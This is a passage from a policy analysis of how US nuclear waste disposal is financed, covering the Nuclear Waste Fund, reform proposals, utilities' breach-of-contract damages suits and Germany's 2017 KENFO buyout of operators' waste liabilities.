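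The Standard Contract strengthens the claim because, unlike most federal contracts, it has no clause making the government's obligations depend on appropriations. Hezir also cites *Lynch v. United States* (1934), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could cut benefits it had granted as a gift but could not save money by repudiating its contracts.

This reading goes too far because a commitment to pay is not a right to be paid on demand. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury has to provide the money once Congress has appropriated it. Utilities have a contractual right to disposal and can sue when it doesn't come, but they can't draw on the fund, and the Department of Energy can't without an appropriation. An ordinary bondholder gets cash when a bond matures, but when one of the fund's securities matures, the proceeds stay in the fund unless Congress has voted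 to spend them.

The law therefore specifies what the money is for and how much the Treasury owes, but not when the Treasury will pay. The timing matters greatly for custody, because guards and casks must be paid for every year. So far, the arrangement has been much better at protecting the money from other uses than at making it available for its intended purpose.

### The 2012 plan to match fees to spending

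Reformers have tried to change this since 1984, when an advisory panel proposed moving the programme to a federal corporation outside the budget. In 1999 a House committee approved a bill to take the fund off the budget, and the Bush administration later proposed a law to let the fee offset the spending. None of these proposals became law. One obstacle is that any bill letting the programme spend without appropriations creates new mandatory spending, for which Congress is supposed to find savings elsewhere. Hezir pointed out that budget officials would count only the programme's likely spending over the next ten years, not the fund's whole balance, which was then $24 billion.

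The Blue Ribbon Commission proposed a two-part first step that needed no new law on the fee. Utilities would together pay into the Fund only as much as Congress appropriated that year and put the rest of their fees into irrevocable trust accounts at outside institutions, as they already do to pay for dismantling reactors. Budget officials would then reclassify the fee so that it counted directly against the appropriation. A $500 million repository appropriation matched by $500 million in fees would count as zero net spending, so it would not compete with other programs for funding. Fees already offset about 90% of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appropriation in this way.

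This was a good design, since it would have kept new money out of the Treasury until the programme needed it. But it would have increased the reported deficit by the amount utilities held back, and Congress could still have refused to appropriate anything. In 1998 utilities had turned down a similar offer from Federico Peña, then Secretary of Energy, to let them keep the surplus fees and some of the investment returns if they gave up their claims over late disposal.

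The plan applied to future fees, but the court stopped the fee two years later, so budget officials now have almost nothing to reclassify. Only the balance is left, which the commission had expected to be the hardest part to release. The commission proposed transferring it to a new federal corporation on a fixed schedule, starting ten years after the corporation's creation. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, objected in 2011 that giving the job to another federal body would not solve the underlying problem.

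### The reactor-owner corporation of January 2026

*The Path Forward for Nuclear Waste in the U.S.* (Barrett, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2026) proposes a corporation led by reactor owners, with the working name NuCorp. Lake Barrett once ran the Department of Energy's waste programme, and Allison Macfarlane chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The proposal is modelled on countries that have made more progress, including Finland and Sweden, where reactor owners set up the companies that dispose of their waste.

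NuCorp would start with the interest, which the proposal estimates at about $1.8 billion a year, and get access to the principal later. Congress would pass one law transferring the interest every year without further votes, and NuCorp would put whatever it didn't use into escrow. The proposal cites as a precedent the Great American Outdoors Act of 2020, in which Congress made money in the Land and Water Conservation Fund available "without further appropriation". The precedent is stronger than the proposal suggests. In 2011, Hezir had used the same conservation fund as an example of one that Congress could properly control year by year, because no contract obliged the government to spend it. Congress has since released that money, even though the claim to it was weaker than the utilities' claim to the Nuclear Waste Fund.

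Interest alone could pay for the early work. In 2013 the department estimated that evaluating sites and then studying and licensing one would cost $11.8 billion, which is less than seven years of interest, not adjusting for inflation since then. But if NuCorp spent all the interest, the principal would stay fixed in dollars while the cost of a repository rose. At 2% inflation, the principal would lose about a third of its purchasing power in 20 years, when construction would likely begin.

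The escrow account also creates a budget problem. Interest that stays in the Treasury is a transfer within the government, but interest paid to an outside corporation is federal spending, and would probably count in full from the first year whether NuCorp used it or not. Congress would have to offset about $18 billion over ten years or waive its own rules. The group acknowledges that the scoring rules are an obstacle and says that overcoming them will take support from both parties. Paying the money out early is also the plan's main attraction, because a later Congress could not easily withhold money that had already left the Treasury.

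NuCorp would decide whether to bring back the fee and submit its proposal to Congress. Reactor owners would hold most of the seats on its board, and they would have a reason to keep the fee low because they would pay it. The Blue Ribbon Commission had wanted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent regulator, to approve any increase. NuCorp would have an advisory committee of independent experts and representatives of states and tribes, but the committee could only advise and report.

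Spencer (2026), a contributor to the proposal, goes further in *America Can't Duck and Cover From Washington's Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure*. He argues that the government should never have taken responsibility for the waste, because companies have no reason to look for a solution while taxpayers cover their storage costs.

### The White House principles of July 2026

In July 2026 the White House circulated "legislative principles" in Congress, which Northey and Camacho first reported in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (2026). Under the principles, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump administration lays legislative groundwork for hubs, would take Yucca off table* (2026), Congress would end Yucca Mountain's status as the only permitted site and let the department choose one or more Innovation Campuses in willing states. It would also authorise interim storage so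 that reprocessing could take place, make it government policy to encourage the recycling of spent fuel, and create a new office for the campuses.

The administration also wants Congress to restart the fee, according to *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan* (Acharya, 2026). A new plan enacted by Congress would meet one of the court's conditions for charging it again. But under the present budget rules, the payments would again make the deficit look smaller, and the waste programme would still need an appropriation for every dollar it spent.

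Mike Levin, a Democratic congressman from California who co-chairs a caucus on spent fuel, raised much the same objection. He said the government should use the money already in the fund before it talks about restarting the fee, though he thought a fee tied to milestones could work. His order makes sense because opening the fund first would show utilities that their payments can be spent on a repository. A fee that rose as the programme met its milestones would give the department a reason to meet them.

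Congress is in no hurry to act. Mike Lee, the Republican who chairs the Senate energy committee, said only that he would "quite possibly" introduce a bill on Yucca Mountain. John Kennedy, who chairs the Senate subcommittee that drafts the energy and water spending bill, represents Louisiana, one of the states the department has shortlisted for a campus. He said he needed to learn much more before he could support sending the rest of the country's waste there. Even if Congress passes the White House plan, Kennedy's subcommittee will still have a say over the money each year unless the law also changes how the fund pays out.

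### Charging the campuses to the fund

The Department of Energy has meanwhile asked to use the fund for the campuses under existing law. In its 2027 budget request, it seeks the usual $12.04 million and adds to the list of uses the "associated costs" of campus activities that are consistent with section 302 of the Act. The list includes storing, transporting, treating and disposing of spent fuel and material derived from it.

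Some of this is easy to defend, because a campus might include a repository, and the cost of finding a willing host for one is a disposal cost by any reasonable definition. The sum is also small. The total hasn't changed, so any money for the campuses would have to come from the same $12 million that pays for guarding Yucca Mountain, administering the Standard Contract and auditing the accounts, or from the few million dollars left over from earlier years.

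The objection is that the campuses are also meant to enrich uranium, make new fuel and reprocess old fuel, so electricity customers who paid for disposal would be subsidising an industry that sells fuel to reactor operators. The wording may allow this, because "treating" spent fuel could mean either preparing it for burial or the first stage of reprocessing, and the uranium and plutonium recovered by reprocessing are material derived from spent fuel. The department's promise to stay within section 302 limits the risk, but the department would be the first to decide what the section allows.

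The request would also shift costs from taxpayers to the fund if it covered work such as interim storage planning, which general taxation paid for in 2025. Using the fund to plan a repository anywhere but Yucca Mountain could also raise the same conflict with the Act that the court found in 2013. Barrett and colleagues would allow recycling companies to build next to NuCorp's facilities but would bar any use of the fund to build or run their plants. Congress could write that rule into the next appropriation, while the sums are still small.

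## Breach of the disposal contracts and who pays the damages

Congress votes every year on what the Department of Energy may spend from the Nuclear Waste Fund, but it doesn't vote on the damages that the government pays utilities for failing to collect their spent fuel. Taxpayers covered all of those damages, which had reached $12.2 billion by September 2025, slightly more than the $11.5 billion that the disposal programme had spent since 1983.

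### How a missed date became a debt

Utilities sued before the deadline of 31 January 1998, and in 1996 the D.C. Circuit held that the government's duty to take the fuel depended only on the utilities paying the fee.

That ruling defined the duty but awarded no money. Companies with a money claim under a federal contract generally sue in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised trial court in Washington, and appeal to the Federal Circuit, a different court from the D.C. Circuit. Yankee Atomic, a New England company whose reactor had already closed, filed its claim on 18 February 1998, less than three weeks after the deadline. Two related companies, Connecticut Yankee and Maine Yankee, had filed theirs by June, as the Court of Federal Claims recorded in a later round of the same dispute.

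In Maine Yankee's case in 2000, the Federal Circuit found that the breach involved every utility that had signed the Standard Contract. The Court of Federal Claims later quoted its description of them as "the entire nuclear electric industry" in *Wisconsin Electric v. USA* (2009). All the utilities had signed the same text, and the department had collected fuel from none of them, so none had to prove the breach again. When the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant sued, the Court of Federal Claims followed that precedent and found the government liable without a trial. Since then the parties have argued almost entirely about the amount of damages.

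### Why utilities sue every few years

In 2008 the Federal Circuit classed the government's failure as a partial breach of contract, so both sides remain bound and the utilities can claim only the losses they have already suffered. A total breach would have ended the contracts, and each utility would have sued once for all its past and future losses.

That label may look odd, since the department had not collected a single fuel assembly, but it had never repudiated the contract (declared that it would not perform) and was still collecting the fee. Utilities also had little to gain from ending the contract, because nobody would then have had a duty to take their fuel, and a reactor owner needs a Standard Contract to get or renew its licence.

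In 2005 the Federal Circuit held that utilities cannot recover storage costs they have not yet incurred, and the Court of Federal Claims later applied this rule to Dairyland, an electricity cooperative. For example, a utility that spends $9 million a year on storage and sues after five years can claim $45 million. It has to sue again to recover the sixth year's costs, even though everyone expects them.

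The advantage of treating the breach as partial is that the court can base each award on receipts. A single award would have required an estimate of storage costs up to an unknown date, and the department's fee reviews had shown how inaccurate such estimates can be. If storage becomes more expensive or lasts longer than expected, the next claim includes the increase, so the government that caused the delay bears the risk.

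The drawback is that the litigation has no end. The first Yankee cases, filed in 1998, were back before the Federal Circuit in 2012. In *NorthStar Vermont Yankee, LLC v. United States* (2024), the Court of Federal Claims was hearing the third round over one plant, whose owner claimed $191.5 million for 2014 to 2018. The plant had changed hands twice by then, and the right to sue over its fuel had passed to the new owners.

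### Which costs count

A utility can recover only what the breach cost it. In *Yankee Atomic Electric Company v. United States* (2006), the Court of Federal Claims therefore considered whether the government could have foreseen the storage costs and whether its breach was a substantial cause of them. Foreseeability was easier to establish. Courthouse News reports that, in a later round of the litigation, the court found the government had reason to expect "massive difficulties" for the utilities if it failed to perform.

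Causation was harder, because the department would have needed many years to collect all the fuel even if it had started on time. A court therefore has to work out when the department would have reached a particular plant. In 2008 the Federal Circuit sent the first Yankee awards back to the trial judge, James Merow, and told him to use the collection rate in the department's 1987 report. If the assumed rate is faster, the fuel would have left earlier, and the government owes more of the later storage costs.

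Utilities cannot recover all their storage costs. In a case about the Indian Point plant in New York, the Federal Circuit allowed a claim for overheads but refused one for the cost of financing the storage, according to Justia's summary of *Consol. Edison Co. of NY, Inc. v. United States* (2012). A utility that borrows to build a cask store can thus recover the construction cost but not the interest on the loan.

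The government has also tried to subtract from damages the one-time fee that several utilities still owe. In an Arkansas case, Chief Judge Randall Rader of the Federal Circuit upheld a trial court's refusal to allow this. The government's own delay has kept that fee from coming due.

### Where the money comes from

Most utilities no longer go to trial. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) reports 45 suits settled by utilities that own 86% of the reactors involved in the litigation. These utilities have received $8.9 billion and may receive more as their costs continue. Utilities have received another $3.3 billion from 63 court judgments. Eight judgments awarded nothing, utilities withdrew eight cases, and 16 are still pending.

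The government pays the damages from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit that allows the Treasury to pay judgments against the government from general revenue without asking Congress each time. The 2002 appeals court ruling keeps the government from using the Nuclear Waste Fund instead. Had the court allowed it, electricity customers would have funded their own compensation through their disposal payments, and less would have remained for a repository.

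A utility, for example, first pays the guards at a closed plant with money from its customers, and some years later the Treasury repays the utility out of taxes. Meanwhile, the fees that the same customers paid for disposal stay in government securities, earning interest that nobody can spend.

The Judgment Fund paid $500 million in damages in the 2024 fiscal year and $1.1 billion in 2025, according to the congressional memo on Hill Heat. Congress doesn't have to vote on these payments, but it does have to approve any spending that might end the breach. In 2025 it allowed the department to spend $12 million from the waste fund.

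### What the government still owes

| End of September | Paid so far | Estimate of what remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $10.6 billion | $34.1–41.0 billion | $44.7–51.6 billion |
| 2024 | $11.1 billion | $37.6–44.5 billion | $48.7–55.6 billion |
| 2025 | $12.2 billion | $38.6–44.3 billion | $50.8–56.5 billion |

*The 2023 payments and the totals for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from the published figures. Sources: American Nuclear Society, Department of Energy, Hill Heat.*

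The government paid $1.1 billion in damages in the year to September 2025, but the lower estimate of what it still owed rose by $1 billion. The lower estimate of total damages, both paid and still owed, grew by about $6 billion in two years. Total damages are now about as large as the fund for disposing of the fuel.

The government has paid an average of about $800 million a year over the last two years, and at that rate it would need 48 years to pay even the lower figure. The department bases its estimate on the settlements and gets a range by varying how long it assumes each reactor will run. Most American reactors have licences for 60 years, and the regulator can extend them to 80. Reactors that run longer produce more spent fuel, which increases the storage the government must pay for. The department records the lower end of the range as its liability.

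That lower end depends on the department's generous assumption that an interim store will open and take fuel from the reactor sites, at which point the department would start meeting its contracts. The department acknowledges that this requires Congress to provide enough money and amend the 1982 Act. Without the store, utilities would go on paying for storage and claiming the cost as damages.

KPMG qualified its audit opinion on the statements. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), its objections concerned the cost of cleaning up other sites, such as Hanford in Washington State, and not the spent fuel estimate. However, an auditor cannot verify that Congress will change the law.

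### Connecticut Yankee and the trust funds

The three Yankee companies closed their reactors in the 1990s and had finished dismantling them by 2007, but they still store 115 canisters of spent fuel and eight of other radioactive waste. ExchangeMonitor reported in 2019 that each of the three sites cost $8 million to $10 million a year to run, even though Yankee Atomic's site holds 16 canisters in all and Maine Yankee's holds 64. Most of the cost apparently comes from keeping a site guarded and licensed, and little of it depends on the amount of fuel.

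The companies now exist only to look after this fuel. In their third round of litigation, they and the government argued over, among other things, the cost of keeping the corporations in existence (Merow 2016, *Connecticut Yankee Atomic Power Company v. USA*). The second round had brought them $235.3 million, and the fourth brought $103 million. The judge in the fourth round predicted "many more cases".

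The fifth round covered 2017 to 2021, when storage at the three sites cost $145 million, or about $9.7 million per site per year. The government admitted the breach but argued that it owed nothing because the companies had paid the bills from their decommissioning trusts. Federal rules require reactor owners to set aside these funds for dismantling their plants and, in the Yankees' case, looking after the fuel. The Yankees' trusts had received $405 million from electricity customers since the early 1980s, and they earned nearly $185 million on their investments during the five years in dispute. The government reasoned that a company had lost nothing if its trust had earned more than storage cost, so damages would be a windfall.

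The trial court rejected this argument in February 2024 (Leone, *DOE can't make plant owners tap trust funds*, 2024). Both sides then agreed that $145 million would be due if the ruling stood (ExchangeMonitor, *Feds agrees to pay $145M to ex-Yankee operators in latest lawsuit*, 2024). The government appealed, and on 4 September 2026 the Federal Circuit (2026) ruled against it in a precedential opinion, which binds the trial court in later cases.

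The judges held that investment gains in a legally required trust cannot offset the damages from a continuing partial breach. The introduction to their opinion, which Fed Circuit Blog reproduces, presents the appeal as this single question of contract law. The fullest account of their reasons is in *DOE's Nuclear Waste Breach* (2026), an article on Bureaucracy Times, a site that covers federal agencies.

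The judges' first reason was that the trusts' investment gains had not reduced the loss. Contract law lowers damages when the injured party avoids part of the harm, and courts had reduced awards to utilities that cut their pool storage fees or saved money on each load by switching to more highly enriched fuel. The trusts supplied the money for storage, but their gains did not lower the cost of storing and guarding the casks.

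Their second reason was that the gains had nothing to do with the breach. The companies set up the trusts in 1984, 14 years before the department missed its deadline, because federal law required them. The government wanted the court to look at the claim period instead of the date the trusts began, but the judges found no legal authority for that.

Suppose the trusts had held $300 million at the start of 2017, then gained $185 million on their investments and spent $145 million on storage. They would have ended 2021 with $340 million. If the department had collected the fuel, they would have ended with at least $485 million. The breach cost the trusts $145 million, and it would have cost them the same if the markets had fallen.

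Those who called the damages a windfall also overlooked that the money belongs to customers. Once the department takes the fuel and storage ends, the companies have to return what is left in the trusts, including the gains, to the customers who paid in. Customers have already received about $396 million from the earlier awards, according to Bureaucracy Times. Cancelling the damages would have transferred $145 million from customers to the government.

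The government's rule would also have been one-sided, since it did not offer to pay more when a trust lost money. Under the Indian Point ruling, the government doesn't pay a utility's borrowing costs either. If investment gains reduced damages, a utility that had saved in advance would recover less than one that had saved nothing, which is a poor incentive for anyone responsible for long-term custody.

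*Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that Connecticut Yankee asked the trial court for a sixth round of damages in April 2026. The ruling on the fifth round came five months later.

### The contract for new reactors

While the department was paying damages for breaching the old contracts, it wrote an amended Standard Contract that was less risky for itself. It began using this version about 17 years ago for fuel from new reactors that several companies were planning. Bowen and Ponangi found that the department didn't publish the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and apparently never explained the changes. The public could comment on the original contract in 1983 but not on the amended one.

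Under the amended contract, the department must finish collecting a reactor's fuel within ten years after its operating licence, including any extension, expires. For a reactor that opens in 2030 and runs for 60 years, the deadline would be 2100, or 2120 if the regulator extended the licence to 80 years. Until the deadline, the owner has to store the fuel and has no claim for the cost. In 2010 a senior department official told Congress that any liability for a reactor opening in 2020 would most likely not begin until the end of the century.

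If the department misses this deadline too, the contract limits the damages to $5 million a year, adjusted for inflation from January 2008. The adjusted limit was about $6 million a year during the period of the Yankees' fifth claim. If this limit had applied to each of their three sites, they would have recovered about $90 million of their $145 million.

The department may not owe even that. Neither party is liable for a failure due to causes beyond its control and without its fault, and the amended text counts "acts or inaction of Congress" that affect the department's ability to accept fuel on time as such a cause. Bowen and Ponangi conclude that this could remove the government's liability altogether if Congress never funds a programme. Congress has provided no money for Yucca Mountain since 2010, so the department could have used the same excuse for much of the present breach if the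 old contracts had contained it.

The clause protects the department only when Congress's inaction is outside the department's control, so a utility could point out that the Obama administration requested no money for Yucca Mountain for several years from fiscal year 2011. The department would have trouble blaming Congress for withholding money that the administration had not requested. No court will need to decide the point for decades, and by then the evidence about who requested what will be very old.

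Bowen and Ponangi accept that the changes make sense for limiting the government's losses, and they note that the Department of Justice may oppose any increase in the government's potential liability. They still want the Department of Energy to set an earlier date and drop the excuse about Congress, or at least want Congress to hold hearings. They worry that nothing in the contract gives the Department of Energy a reason to act soon, so the fuel will probably stay where it is for later generations to deal with.

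The amended contract would also be a poor bargain for utilities if the fee returned, as the White House proposed in July 2026. The fee is now zero, so the owner of a new reactor gets a weak promise for free. If Congress restored the old fee for everyone, that owner would pay the same tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour as the owner of an old reactor, for a much weaker promise.

### Did the damages make the government act?

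The record mostly suggests that the damages did not push the government to meet its disposal obligations. The Department of Energy has collected no fuel in the 28 years since the deadline. In 2010, after courts had found the government in breach and begun to award damages, it abandoned Yucca Mountain, its only repository project, despite the prospect of paying for decades of storage. The department's clearest response to the lawsuits was to reduce its liability in the next contract.

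The budget explains much of this. Neither the department nor the congressional subcommittee that funds it pays the damages. The subcommittee would have to cut other programmes to pay for a store, and the savings would come years later and go to a Treasury account it doesn't control. Utilities that receive compensation also have less reason to press for a solution, as Spencer of the NuCorp group has complained. In fiscal year 2025 Congress gave the department $55 million for planning storage and managing the waste, a twentieth of what the Judgment Fund paid in damages.

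There is some evidence on the other side. The Office of Representative Mike Levin's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (2026) lists nearly $250 million in federal funding since 2019 for managing spent fuel and moving it off sites like San Onofre, a closed plant on the California coast. Congress provided $100 million of that for fiscal year 2026, although the administration had requested $55 million for its waste management plans. The money has paid for a search for a willing host for an interim store and for a certified railcar to carry the fuel. Levin attributes the change to his own work in Congress and the dangers of keeping fuel beside the Pacific, so the report is weak evidence that the damages caused it.

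Any pressure the damages put on the government is to move the fuel, because the department expects to meet its contracts once it accepts the fuel for transport from the reactor sites. An interim store would therefore reduce the damages much sooner than a repository that is decades away, which may help explain why the department's estimates depend on such a store. The pressure would also ease once the fuel had moved, even though the fuel would still need permanent disposal.

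Damages have paid for custody much better than the Nuclear Waste Fund. They have repaid utilities for most of the cost of guarding the fuel, in good budget years and bad, which the fund has never done. But the payments come late and don't cover the cost of borrowing. They also depend on a company that holds a contract, keeps its receipts and can afford to sue. The three Yankee companies have stayed in existence for decades after they last sold electricity. If the owner of a new reactor did the same, it would have no claim until ten years after its licence expired, and could then recover at most $5 million a year in 2008 prices.

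## The German buyout of 2017: paying the state to take over the liability

An American utility that wants to recover its storage costs has to stay in existence, look after the fuel and sue every few years. German reactor operators avoid most of this. In July 2017 they paid about €24.1 billion into KENFO, and from 2019 a state-owned company took over their spent fuel and its storage buildings. If storage and disposal cost more than planned, KENFO cannot collect the difference from the operators. This arrangement is a liability transfer, in which one party pays another to take over an obligation and the risk that its cost will rise.

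### Provisions and the companies behind them

Before 2017 the operators owed the full cost of their waste, even if it exceeded the estimates. On paper this protected taxpayers far better than the American fee, because the Secretary of Energy could not collect more for electricity already sold.

The operators held the money as provisions in their own accounts. A company with a provision of €5 billion owns assets such as power stations and shares in subsidiaries, and it expects to turn enough of them into cash when the costs fall due. If the power stations lose half their value, the provision stays at €5 billion but the company has less to pay it with. Irrek and Vorfeld (2015), in *Liquidität und Werthaltigkeit der Anlage der freien Mittel*, examined the assets behind the provisions for the Green group in the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

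FÖS (2014), a German think tank on environmental economics, identified two ways the operators' funding could fall short. Their provisions might prove too small, because the work cost more than planned or the money earned too little. The companies might also be insolvent when the bills came due, or have reorganised to avoid paying them. FÖS wanted operators to publish their provisions for each reactor, and it proposed a public fund to protect against insolvency.

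After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors by the end of 2022, after which they would earn nothing. The utilities were already in economic trouble, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Securing utility payments for the nuclear clean-up*, and the government wanted to keep the public from having to pay for the clean-up. The economy ministry commissioned a legal opinion, Becker Büttner Held's *Finanzielle Vorsorge im Kernenergiebereich* (2014), on the risks of the existing system and the options for reform.

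### The audit and the commission

The ministry then hired the auditing firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton, which in October 2015 produced the first transparent breakdown of the expected costs and concluded that the operators had made "sufficient provisions", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The four big operators, E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall, said the auditors had accepted accounting practices that the companies had used for decades.

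Whether a provision is sufficient depends heavily on the return it is assumed to earn. The government later used the auditors' method to price the buyout, with money earning 4.58% a year and costs rising by 1.6% and a further 1.97%. If costs rise at both rates, a job that would cost €100 million at 2017 prices will cost about €321 million in 2050. One euro invested at 4.58% grows to €4.38 over those 33 years, so the operator needs about €73 million in 2017 to pay for the job. At a return of 3.58%, it needs about €101 million. A provision calculated at 4.58% would therefore be more than a quarter short if the return were 3.58%.

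The auditors' finding also left open whether the companies could produce the cash in 2050. In the same month the government appointed a commission, known by its German initials, KFK, to review how Germany would pay for leaving nuclear power. In April 2016 the commission unanimously put the operators' share of storage and disposal costs at €17.2 billion, or €23.3 billion with a surcharge for risk.

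In SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KFK-Abschlussbericht* (2016), Ute Vogt, who sat on the commission for the Social Democrats, called the result a fair and workable compromise after hard bargaining. Parliament passed a package based on the proposal in December 2016, and the package came into force on 16 June 2017, according to the economy ministry (later BMWK).

### What the operators kept and what the state took

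The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Neuordnung der Verantwortung in der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (2017) is a package of four new laws. One created KENFO, one moved the duties from the operators to the state, one made the operators disclose their remaining provisions, and one made parent companies liable for their reactor subsidiaries.

The operators still have to package the waste and dismantle their reactors. They have to start dismantling without delay, so they can't seal a closed reactor and leave it for a later generation. The state takes over once the waste is in a suitable container. BGZ, the state-owned storage company, accepts spent fuel only in casks that meet the storage facility's conditions, and the nuclear regulator has to confirm that they do. If an operator neglects the packaging of waste that gives off little heat, BGZ can set a deadline, then have the work done and bill the operator.

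Dividing the risk here makes sense because operators can plan and control the work of cutting up reactors and filling containers. According to Germany's federal environment ministry, the operators' provisions for this work at the end of 2024 consisted of €7.2 billion for running the plants after closure, €4.6 billion for dismantling them and €5.9 billion for treating and packaging the waste.

The duty to pay for repositories passed to KENFO as soon as an operator had paid its base amount, but the duty to store the waste and deliver it to a repository passes to BGZ only when BGZ receives the waste. Transfers of spent fuel could begin on 1 January 2019, when the operators also had to give BGZ their fuel storage facilities free of charge. Most of the storage facilities for other waste followed a year later. Germany had 18 months between taking the money and taking over the first fuel storage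 facilities. The US Department of Energy had 15 years between starting to charge its fee and its deadline for collecting fuel, which it missed.

The buyout covers only waste from commercial power reactors. Federal and state budgets pay for waste from public research centres and other state bodies. The Bundesumweltministerium expects this to cost €15.2 billion between 2023 and 2080, excluding repositories. Germany's cost-sharing formula, however, assigns large commercial reactors 96.5% of the cost of a repository for all types of waste.

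### How the price came to €24.1 billion

The Bundestag attached a price list to the Act, with a base amount and a 35.47% surcharge for each of 25 reactors. The base amount is the present value of the storage and disposal costs the planners expected. The Emsland plant had the highest price, at about €1.5 billion in all, and a small research reactor in Karlsruhe had the lowest, at €9 million.

These figures relied on estimates of what the operators would spend on storage and disposal in 2015 and 2016, and the Act allowed the ministry to replace the estimates with audited spending. The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie's *Verordnung zur Änderung des Anhangs 2 des Entsorgungsfondsgesetzes* (2017) did this two weeks before payment was due, raising the total by €190 million.

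The last component was interest. Under the Act, the base amount of €17.53 billion earned 4.58% a year from 1 January 2017 until payment was due on 1 July, or about €0.40 billion. The surcharge earned no interest before 1 July.

| Billions of euros | Base amount | Risk surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2016 | 17.20 | 6.10 | 23.30 |
| Act, January 2017 | 17.39 | 6.17 | 23.56 |
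| Corrected price list, June 2017 | 17.53 | 6.22 | 23.75 |
| Half a year's interest | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
| **Due on 1 July 2017** | **17.93** | **6.22** | **24.15** |

*The interest and the final row are calculated from the Act and the corrected price list. Figures may not add up because of rounding. Sources: Bundestag, Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie, Bundesumweltministerium.*

The result matches the €24.1 billion that the operators transferred on 3 July, the first Monday after the deadline.

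The small increase from €17.20 billion to €17.53 billion is the net result of two larger changes. If the commission's figure was a value for the end of 2014, as the correction for 2015 and 2016 suggests, two years of interest at 4.58% would have raised it to about €18.8 billion, and the operators' own spending in those years would have reduced it by about €1.3 billion.

According to a footnote in the corrected price list, the ministry calculated the surcharge by dividing 23.3 by 17.2 and subtracting one. The commission had agreed on both totals. The same percentage applies to every reactor, so it doesn't measure the risk attached to any particular plant's waste.

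Operators could pay the base amount and delay the surcharge until the end of 2022 at 4.58% interest, as Clean Energy Wire's *German utilities buy out of nuclear waste liability for 23.6 bln euros* explained when the bill appeared. They could also agree on instalments until the end of 2026, at the same interest or more, if they put up security and paid at least a fifth immediately. None of them deferred any of the surcharge. A company that could borrow for less than 4.58% had good reason to pay at once, and paying also ended its exposure to rising costs.

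### What an operator owed without the surcharge

The Bundesregierung, the federal government, explained in its bill that the surcharge was meant to cover the risk of higher costs and lower interest. An operator that paid only the base amount would have kept part of that risk. A federal agency, the Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, would have had to demand a further payment whenever KENFO looked likely to run short within the next ten years. The Act set the amount as

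further payment = expected shortfall × (operator's unpaid surcharge / surcharge for all reactors)

The surcharge for the Brokdorf plant was €383 million of the €6,217 million total, or about 6.2%. If its owners had paid only the base amount, they would have owed the same share of any shortfall, which is about €308 million if KENFO had expected to be €5 billion short and about €616 million if it had expected to be €10 billion short. The Act set no upper limit, and the agency could have demanded another payment if a new gap appeared.

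Under the formula, the further payments of any operator, large or small, would exceed its surcharge only if the shortfalls added up to more than €6.2 billion. An operator deciding whether to pay the surcharge was therefore betting on whether the shortfalls would exceed that total, after allowing for the years between the surcharge and any further payments.

If the gap appeared in 2070, the €6.2 billion surcharge, invested in 2017, would have grown to about €67 billion at 4.58% a year but only about €10.5 billion at 1%. A company confident of earning 4.58% might have done better to keep the surcharge and risk having to cover the gap, whereas a cautious one would have paid to end its liability. Companies also tend to value certainty because lenders and shareholders dislike a debt with no upper limit.

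All the operators paid to end their liability, so the state bears any later shortfall. The Act does not expressly guarantee KENFO's bills. It bars KENFO from borrowing and, apart from a possible short-term loan in 2017, bars the federal budget from paying money in. KENFO must close when its money runs out, but it only reimburses the federal government for storage and disposal, so the government will still have the waste. If money is left after the work is done, the government keeps it.

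### Parent companies and the contract

Under the parent liability law, a company that owns at least half of a reactor operator, or otherwise controls it, has to pay if the operator cannot or will not. If an operator has several parents, each is liable for the whole debt. Parents remain liable even if the operator is dissolved.

A parent that gave up control of an operator after 1 June 2016 is still liable. That date is almost eight months before the Act, so companies could not escape liability by reorganising while parliament debated it. For the further payments to KENFO, the law also extended liability to companies that a parent had spun off and to buyers who had acquired part of a parent's assets for less than a fair price. Every operator paid the surcharge, so these extra clauses have no debts left to cover. Parents remain liable for dismantling and packaging, and this liability can last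 until the repository that holds the operator's waste has closed.

The operators also wanted protection, because parliament could later reverse their release from liability. The Act therefore authorised the economy ministry to sign a contract with the operators and their parent companies. The contract could fix the payments and the transfer of duties as they stood when the Act came into force, and it could require the companies to drop lawsuits. The ministry and the four utilities signed in June 2017 (Clean Energy Wire, *Ministry signs contract on nuclear fund with utilities*, 2017). Davies, Kassow and Wilhelm, lawyers who described the deal for clients, point out that the government can't change a contract on its own the way parliament can change a law.

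American utilities also got a contract, and they have received more than $12 billion in damages because the government never provided the service it promised. The German contract protects the companies from further bills. That is much easier for a government to deliver, since it only has to refrain from charging them again.

### Why the European Commission approved the deal

European Union law restricts state aid, which is government help that gives particular companies an advantage. Taking over a company's liability can be such an advantage, so the Bundestag had made the whole package conditional on EU approval. The European Commission (2017) approved the package on 16 June, and the Act came into force the same day.

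The Commission found that the deal involved state aid. According to Kraev (2017), in *EC Clears Creation Of €24 Billion Public Fund For Handling Radwaste*, it concluded that the aid didn't exceed what Germany needed to get the money for waste management into public hands and protect it from changes in the operators' finances. It also concluded that any distortion of competition would be limited. Germany had argued that it might otherwise have to pay the full cost if the operators ran into difficulties.

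The Commission accepted the main reason for the buyout but also confirmed that the operators had received state aid, so both sides of the later dispute can cite the ruling. Its approval didn't mean that €24.1 billion was the right price.

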